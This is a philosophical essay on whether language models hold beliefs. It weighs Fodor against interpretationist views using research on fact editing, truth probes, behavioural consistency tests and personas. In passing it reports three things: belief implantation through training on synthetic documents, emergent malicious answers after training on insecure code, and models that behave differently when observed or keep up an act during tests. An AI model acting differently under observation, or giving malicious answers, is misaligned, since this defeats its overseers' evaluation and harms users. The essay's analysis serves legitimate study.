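Beliefs must be separate enough that a person can lose one and keep the rest, but they must also lead to other beliefs. Someone who believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would still think the Louvre was in Paris, but would stop expecting to see the tower from the museum's steps. Meng's method does fairly well on the first requirement and badly on the second. It seems to change what the model says when certain words come up, which is only part of what a belief would affect.

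The edits were also poor evidence about where facts are stored. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. But in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing gave no guidance about which layer to edit. They could often override a fact by changing weights in a layer other than the one where tracing had located it. An edit may redirect the processing without changing what the model originally stored.

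In 2025 Stewart Slocum and colleagues asked how deeply a model believes a fact that researchers have implanted. They used three criteria: whether the model applies the fact to related problems several steps away, whether it holds on to the fact when someone challenges it or asks it to check its own reasoning, and whether probes find the same kind of activations as for facts it learned in the ordinary way. Editing the weights directly and stating the fact in the prompt both did poorly. The researchers often succeeded with a slower method, in which they had a language model write many documents that presented the false claim as true and then trained the target model on them. Even this produced only shallow beliefs when the claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

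The successful method, training on documents, is the least like adding a sentence to a box. The documents present the claim in many settings, along with its consequences, and training on them can change weights throughout the network. A defender of Fodor could say that this is only a clumsy way of writing one sentence into the model, as a teacher may need twenty lessons to get a single point across. If so, the direct edit, which added one association at one place, should have come closer to success than it did. The difficulty of instilling implausible claims also suggests that whether training instills a claim depends on much else the model has learned. The same is true of people, and Fodor never denied it, but this dependence makes it harder to identify any one change in the weights as the new belief.

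### A mark of truth without a store of sentences

For Fodor, believing that P requires having an inner representation that means that P and standing in the belief relation to it. A truth direction is at best evidence for the relation. A statement's position along this direction is a single number, which may be the same for "Paris is in France" and "The Moon orbits the Earth". The number might mark both statements as true, but whatever distinguishes them must be somewhere else in the model.

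While the model is processing a statement, the rest of the activations can supply that difference. Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) on short texts that say who lives where. One of their probes identifies names, another identifies countries, and a third identifies which name goes with which country, so together they can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a mere list of active concepts could not show who loves whom and who hates whom. In the model, the parts of one proposition share a matching tag, which avoids this problem. Activations like these, together with a mark of truth that the model used, would come quite close to Fodor's picture of a thought that occurs as a step in reasoning.

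They would not show that the model had stored the thought beforehand, because the researcher supplies the sentence and the model responds to it. A clerk can stamp applications as valid or invalid without already having a copy on file of every application he would approve. He may check them against a register, a map or a set of rules, and the stamps don't show which he used.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied how a model might come to mark statements internally as true or false. They trained a very small model on texts in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false statements with other false ones. In such texts, recognising a falsehood helps to predict what comes next, because more falsehoods are likely to follow. The model memorised individual facts in a few steps of training, and only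 much later began to separate true statements from false ones along a direction in its internal activations. In this model at least, the facts were not stored in the truth direction, since the model had learned them before the direction existed. Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary language models, though their account of how it arises rests mainly on the small one.

Simon Goldstein and Levinstein argued in "Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?" (2024) that language models have representations by the standards of all the leading theories, because their activations carry information about the world, stand in suitable causal relations to it, share some of its structure, and do what training selected them to do. They rejected familiar objections, such as that models have no senses or merely repeat their training data. They were less confident that models have beliefs and desires,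 which also require stable dispositions to act, because they found the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

Their case for representations is persuasive, and the Othello experiments alone nearly establish it. But Dennett's question to Fodor about psychology applies here too. These representations may be inner states with contents and causal powers and still be too unlike beliefs to vindicate folk psychology. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether the representations he defends amount to beliefs.

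On lasting beliefs, the evidence so far favours Fodor's opponents. If a model stored each fact as a separate sentence, a researcher who found the sentence could change it, and the model would then reason from the new sentence as it had from the old one. Nobody has managed this. The edits that are easiest to confine to one fact produce the fewest of the effects a belief would have, and the training that produces most of those effects makes changes that researchers cannot trace to any one item in the weights. Better tools may find such items, and most of these experiments used models far smaller than the largest in use. For now, a researcher who wants to know whether a model believes that the hotel is closed can learn more from what the model concludes about the butler than from any particular set of weights.

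## Predicting language models by the beliefs ascribed to them

Suppose a researcher can predict what a model will conclude about the butler by ascribing to it the belief that the hotel is closed. Fodor would treat her success as, at best, a clue to what is inside the model. An interpretationist thinks the model has the belief if such predictions succeed widely enough. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman examined language models from this standpoint in "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025). They define a system as having certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder quote this definition in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026).

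"Well enough" is vague, but it excludes some interpretations that fit a model's behavior trivially. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a good interpretation on this view ascribes a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires without dividing the system too finely. An observer who ascribed new beliefs to a model for every sentence it printed could fit anything it did, but couldn't use those beliefs to predict what it would do next.

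Some philosophers think models have already met the standard. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that when a model uses a new name to refer to a new thing, its behaviour is easier to explain by beliefs, desires and intentions than by the details of how the model works. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of an agent, built around a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Ascribing that goal to the agent makes sense of what it does next. But an observer can often find a belief to fit a single episode once she knows how it ended. To show that a model meets the standard, she has to predict answers she hasn't yet seen.

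### Sixteen questions about one case

Alex Smolin, an economist, and Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, designed a test of this kind. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's profile and judges whether he or she has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. The model reads what one player knows and judges whether another is a werewolf.
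- **Social science.** The model reads about two versions of a survey experiment and judges which produced the higher average response.

In one Werewolf case, the model sees the game from the point of view of Alex, the doctor. Seven players are alive, two of them werewolves, and hardly anyone has spoken. Alex knows he isn't a werewolf, so each of the other six, including Jamie, has about a one in three chance of being one.

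For each case, Smolin and Wilder used sixteen separate prompts. In three, they asked the model how likely something was, as a number, on a verbal scale, or by choosing a range. In the other thirteen, they asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. One of these left the standard for deciding to the model, and the rest came in matched sets of three that described the same choice in different ways. For example, the model was told to test the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent, told that missing the disease would be nine times as bad as a needless test, or offered a bet that would win nine points if the patient was ill and lose one point if he wasn't.

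These are the same choice for anyone who wants the best average result. If the probability of disease is *p*, a bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth *pr* − (1 − *p*) on average. This is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1), which is 10 per cent when *r* is nine.

The prompts also avoid the problem of the man with the umbrella, whose beliefs and desires an observer has to ascribe together. Most of the prompts state what the model should aim for, which leaves only its belief to work out. (For the same reason, the experiment is little evidence about what models want when nobody has told them.)

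### One number behind the answers

Smolin and Wilder hypothesize that a single hidden number, *z*, underlies a model's answers to all sixteen prompts about a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief, for instance that the patient is ill.

When the model reports a probability, they assume that the report varies around *z*:

report ~ Beta(*z*φ, (1 − *z*)φ)

The Beta distribution describes random numbers between 0 and 1. With these settings its average is *z*, and a larger φ means less scatter. If *z* were 1/8 and φ were 50, for example, the reports would typically differ from *z* by about five percentage points.

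For a yes-or-no decision, they assume that

logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(*z*), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)) and β > 0

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(*z*) = −α/β, so an observer can calculate how strong a belief has to be before the model acts on it. Each prompt has its own α and β. Smolin and Wilder estimate these, φ and the overall distribution of *z* from training cases.

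The equations had to be simple for a reason that also applies to Dennett's patterns. If any rule could connect *z* to the answers, one number could encode any behaviour, just as a long enough table can match the states of a rock to the moves of a chess game. A rule that can only make "yes" more likely as *z* rises leaves much less room for such encoding.

In a stricter version, the same α and β apply to every choice that comes with a threshold τ:

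logit Pr(yes) = α + β [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

For example, suppose α is 0 and β is 3 (both values are invented). The odds of "yes" are then the cube of the ratio of the odds of *z* to the odds of τ. Suppose also that an observer initially thinks *z* for a certain patient is equally likely to be 1/16, 1/8 or 1/4. She asks the model whether to test him at three thresholds, and it answers yes at 5 and 10 per cent and no at 20 per cent.

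If *z* is 1/8, its odds are 1 to 7, while the odds of a 10 per cent threshold are 1 to 9. Dividing the first by the second gives 9/7, and cubing this gives about 2.1, so the probability of "yes" is 2.1/3.1, or 0.68. The other entries in this table come from the same calculation:

| *z* | Yes at 5% | Yes at 10% | No at 20% | All three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
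| 1/8 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The last column adds up to about 0.95. Dividing each entry by this total gives the observer's new probabilities for the three values of *z*, which are about 12, 58 and 30 per cent. She can now predict answers she hasn't seen. She expects the model to report a probability of about 15 per cent, the average of *z* under her new probabilities. She gives it a 70 per cent chance of accepting a bet that wins nine points or loses one, and an 8 per cent chance of accepting one that wins two points or loses one. Smolin and Wilder do the same with a continuous range of values for *z* and many more answers.

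### How well the predictions did

In the main test, they worked out *z* from a model's three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the model's thirteen decisions. They then worked out *z* from the decisions and predicted the reports. They scored the predictions by concordance and *R*². Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that are predicted in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5. *R*² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

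For the strongest models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and *R*² about 60 to 90 per cent, and their decisions came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed value of *z*. Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions still tended to follow *z*, but weakly and with a lot of noise.

Smolin and Wilder also estimated the equations from two domains and used them to predict decisions in the third. In another test, they left out all the bets and predicted those. The predictions for the strongest models remained accurate, with *R*² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Adding a second hidden number for each case or allowing a more flexible link between *z* and the answers made almost no difference. For the best models, a single reported probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

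If *z* is the model's whole opinion about whether a patient is ill, someone who knows *z* should learn nothing more about whether the patient is ill from the model's decisions. Suppose a doctor called two patients equally likely to be ill, but regularly tested the one who turned out to be ill. She would know something that she had left out of her stated opinion. Smolin and Wilder looked for such extra information in models' decisions and found little in the most capable models.

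This is a real pattern in Dennett's sense. One number and a few fixed rules capture much of the information in sixteen separate answers, even for kinds of question the rules were not fitted to. The result is also stronger evidence than a list of sensible replies, because it shows that the replies fit together as a belief would make them fit.

Each prompt made this easier by telling the model to write out its reasoning before it answered. A capable model could estimate the probability in words and then apply the rule it was given. But it answered the prompts separately, so it still had to reach about the same estimate each time.

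A more basic limitation is that much simpler things could pass the test in a single domain. A spreadsheet that calculated each patient's risk from age and blood pressure, then compared it with any threshold it received, would be perfectly predictable from that one number. Dennett could say that the spreadsheet has a minimal kind of belief, as he said of chess programs. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, thinks that a theory like Dennett's ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. A language model has a better claim to beliefs than the spreadsheet because its answers fit together across very different subjects, but the experiment covered only three.

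Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything. They also leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state. Fodor could add that the researchers chose one proposition for each case, so the results don't show how a model represents that proposition or combines it with others.

### Believing and merely accepting

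Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers who look for beliefs inside a model also need to test its behaviour. Their main reason rests on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. Accepting something means relying on it when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. For example, someone who finds a mushroom that is probably edible may treat it as poisonous when she plans dinner. She accepts that it is poisonous, but if a botanist offered her a small bet, she would bet that it was edible.

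An acceptance could do well on the four tests for belief that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed. It affects what someone does, it can concern any subject, and it has to fit reasonably well with the other things she accepts. A probe that finds a state in a model that does well on these tests may therefore have found an acceptance rather than a belief. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. What someone believes should change with the evidence but not with what is at stake, whereas what she accepts may change when a mistake would be more serious. Researchers would have to build the right changes into the statements they train a probe on, and Friedman and Duede think working out how to do this is a research task in itself.

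Friedman and Duede compare the problem to one in the study of electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had mapped how the fish's nervous system responds to signals that cover the whole body. Watching the fish hunt showed them that prey produces signals covering only a small area, and that the broad signals come mainly from other fish. When they tested the small signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, the prompts, the available tools and how much of the conversation the model can see. They think scientists can learn much of what they need this way without deciding whether models have mental states at all.

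Smolin and Wilder's experiment already does some of what Friedman and Duede want. Its prompts about a patient treat missing the disease as anywhere from twice to nineteen times as bad as a needless test, while the evidence stays the same. If a model merely accepted that patients were ill whenever a mistake would be serious, it would recommend testing even those whose risk was below the stated threshold. The decisions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder plot thresholds, stayed close to the thresholds in the prompts. This favours belief over acceptance, though the stakes were hypothetical.

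But behaviour can be a performance. Suppose a model is instructed to answer as a doctor who thinks kidney disease is everywhere. All sixteen answers might fit a single high value of *z*, but that value would reflect the doctor's opinion, and the model might answer very differently without the instruction. The Muscovite who pretended to approve of the purges raised the same difficulty for behaviourists. Testing the model in more contexts helps if it drops the act in some of them, but a model that could recognise a test might keep up the act until the test ended. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural tests must allow for models that act differently when they detect that someone is observing them.

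Evidence from inside a model might expose a performance, just as a good enough brain scan might have exposed the Muscovite. However, Beckmann and Butlin report a complication found by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2026). When a model takes on a different character, the direction in its activations that marks statements as true or false changes which statements it marks as true. An actor playing a flat-earther still thinks the earth is round, but a model playing one may have no such separate opinion, at least along that direction. It may therefore be wrong to ask what the model believes apart from any character.

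### Which thing has the belief

Millions of people can use the same model at once, and it may tell one of them that a patient's risk is 10 per cent and another that it is 20. If there is a belief here, it is not obvious what has it. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, approaches this question using the term "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they are genuine beliefs. The question of what has them arises either way. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that philosophers will eventually have to say whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs.

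Beckmann and Butlin set out the main candidates:

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, wherever it runs | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Hardware | The machine that runs the model | One conversation may move between machines, and one machine handles many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | A service may switch models partway through |
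| Thread | One conversation, even if the model changes | Its parts may have little in common except the transcript |

Chalmers favours the thread. Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a better candidate, because of what a model carries forward as it writes. For each token, the model stores lists of numbers that it can use later. One fairly small model has 8 channels at each of 80 layers for every earlier token, so predicting the token after the first hundred draws on 64,000 separate channels.

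These channels can carry something like an intention. Researchers at Anthropic gave a version of Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. A pattern for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the second line, and the line ended with that word. If a different model took over halfway, it would receive the words but not the stored numbers, so it would have to process the text again from the beginning and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. By contrast, when the same model moves to another machine, it recreates almost exactly the same internal states.

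Smolin and Wilder found a way to measure how much the particular conversation matters. They took 30 cases from each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each. They then continued each piece five times and asked for a probability, which gave 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model and domain. If answers that follow the same reasoning resemble one another more than they resemble the rest, the reasoning has affected the belief. The measure is

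variance between branches / (variance between branches + variance within branches)

The measure is 0 if the earlier reasoning makes no difference to the answer and 1 if it fully determines it. The typical value was about 0.5, so around half of the variation in a model's answers about a single case came from differences in the reasoning it had written beforehand.

In a second experiment, the two models wrote 20 pieces of reasoning for each case and answered all sixteen prompts after each one. An observer could usually predict a model's answers to some extent from its answers after a different piece of reasoning, but could predict them better from its other answers after the same piece. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes useful to ascribe different beliefs to separate conversations with one model, although those conversations tend to have much in common.

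The experiment does not establish that each conversation is a separate believer. A doctor's estimate of a patient's risk may also depend on which symptom she considers first, and nobody would count her as two people. But the doctor can notice that she said something different yesterday, while two conversations with a model usually have no contact. An interpretationist should ascribe beliefs to whichever unit makes predictions accurate without making them too complicated, and this may differ with the question. The whole model is a sensible choice for predicting answers about whether Paris is in France, but a single conversation is a better choice for whether Jamie is a werewolf, because that answer depends on what the model has read in one particular game.

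A character, or persona, is another candidate. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Later studies traced such changes to directions in a model's activations that affect its behaviour in almost every context. In 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 characters, from "analyst" to "ghost", and found that the characters differed mainly along a few directions. In one model, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation.

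Beckmann and Butlin take these results to show that some characters are stable enough to be believers. The believer could be a character within one conversation, or the same character wherever a model adopts it. This would explain why a model can seem to change its mind about everything when a user talks it out of its usual role. Smolin and Wilder did not test characters, but researchers could use their method to do so by asking a model all sixteen questions in several roles and checking whether its answers fit together better within a role than across roles.

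### Role play and rewording

Sceptics can also argue from the importance of characters. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) described language models as role-playing and said that each can produce a vast range of characters. On one reading, the model has no opinions of its own and the characters are too short-lived to count as believers.

*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) and *Fictionalism about Personas* both compare what chatbots produce to fiction. The second accepts that folk psychology predicts models well, but holds that a persona is only a fictional character that the model generates. A reader can predict that Hamlet will treat his mother badly by ascribing to him the belief that his uncle killed his father. This prediction works even though Hamlet doesn't exist, so if predictive success were enough for belief, it seems that Hamlet would have beliefs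 too.

The comparison between the assistant a model plays and a fictional character is weaker when the model deals with facts outside any story. Hamlet can learn only what Shakespeare has him learn, whereas the assistant can respond to the record of a patient unknown to both its designers and the people who wrote its training texts. Something in the actual system must be tracking that patient's risk. Shakespeare likewise had real beliefs about how sons behave, which helped him make Hamlet believable. The argument from role play therefore gives a good reason to doubt that the belief belongs to the character, but a weaker reason to deny that there is a belief.

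Sceptics also point out that models often fail when someone rewords a question. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare this argument to a tutor's reasoning about a student who does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor would suspect that the student had memorised answers or cheated. Likewise, if a model solves a problem only in its familiar wording, understanding may no longer be the best explanation of its success.

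Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but think that a single failure is seldom strong evidence. Models used to have trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", and so have no direct access to the letters, which makes the failure more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make predictable mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies and a surgeon says "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and some models still gave it when the riddle said that the mother had died.

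These comparisons show that a believer can be inconsistent, but not how inconsistent. Smolin and Wilder's experiment makes that question easier to answer. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to say yes when the prompt described the choice as a bet, so they gave conflicting answers to equivalent questions. Yet within each wording, they still said yes more often as *z* rose. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have degrees of belief but do not turn them consistently into numbers and choices. (A person who dislikes gambling might answer the same way.) Wording had little effect on the strongest models, so a sceptic who relies on such conflicts has a weaker case against them, at least for decisions of this kind.

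Grzankowski and colleagues answer the familiar objection that a model only predicts the next token by arguing that this description fits everything a model prints, so it can't be used to predict which problems the model will get right. A model that completes "2 + 2 =" is predicting a token and also doing a sum. Ascribing a belief or an ability to the model is riskier because it implies that the model will succeed at related tasks, which may turn out to be false.

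They argue that people's readiness to ascribe beliefs to chatbots is some evidence that the ascriptions are right, but that other evidence can outweigh it, as it does for ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. They are more cautious about consciousness, which they think requires much more than belief does. They choose Fodor's account as an example of an undemanding account of belief, and propose that a model that met its conditions would have "F-beliefs", named after Fodor, even if human beliefs involve more.

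Fodor's account doesn't require a believer to feel anything, but it requires much more of a believer's inner structure than Dennett's does. A model could pass all of Smolin and Wilder's tests without meeting those requirements. If its estimate of a patient's risk stays steady across sixteen prompts, that is good evidence that something in the model keeps track of the risk. Researchers can tell only by looking inside the model whether this is an inner state that means the patient is ill and causes the model's decisions because it has that meaning.
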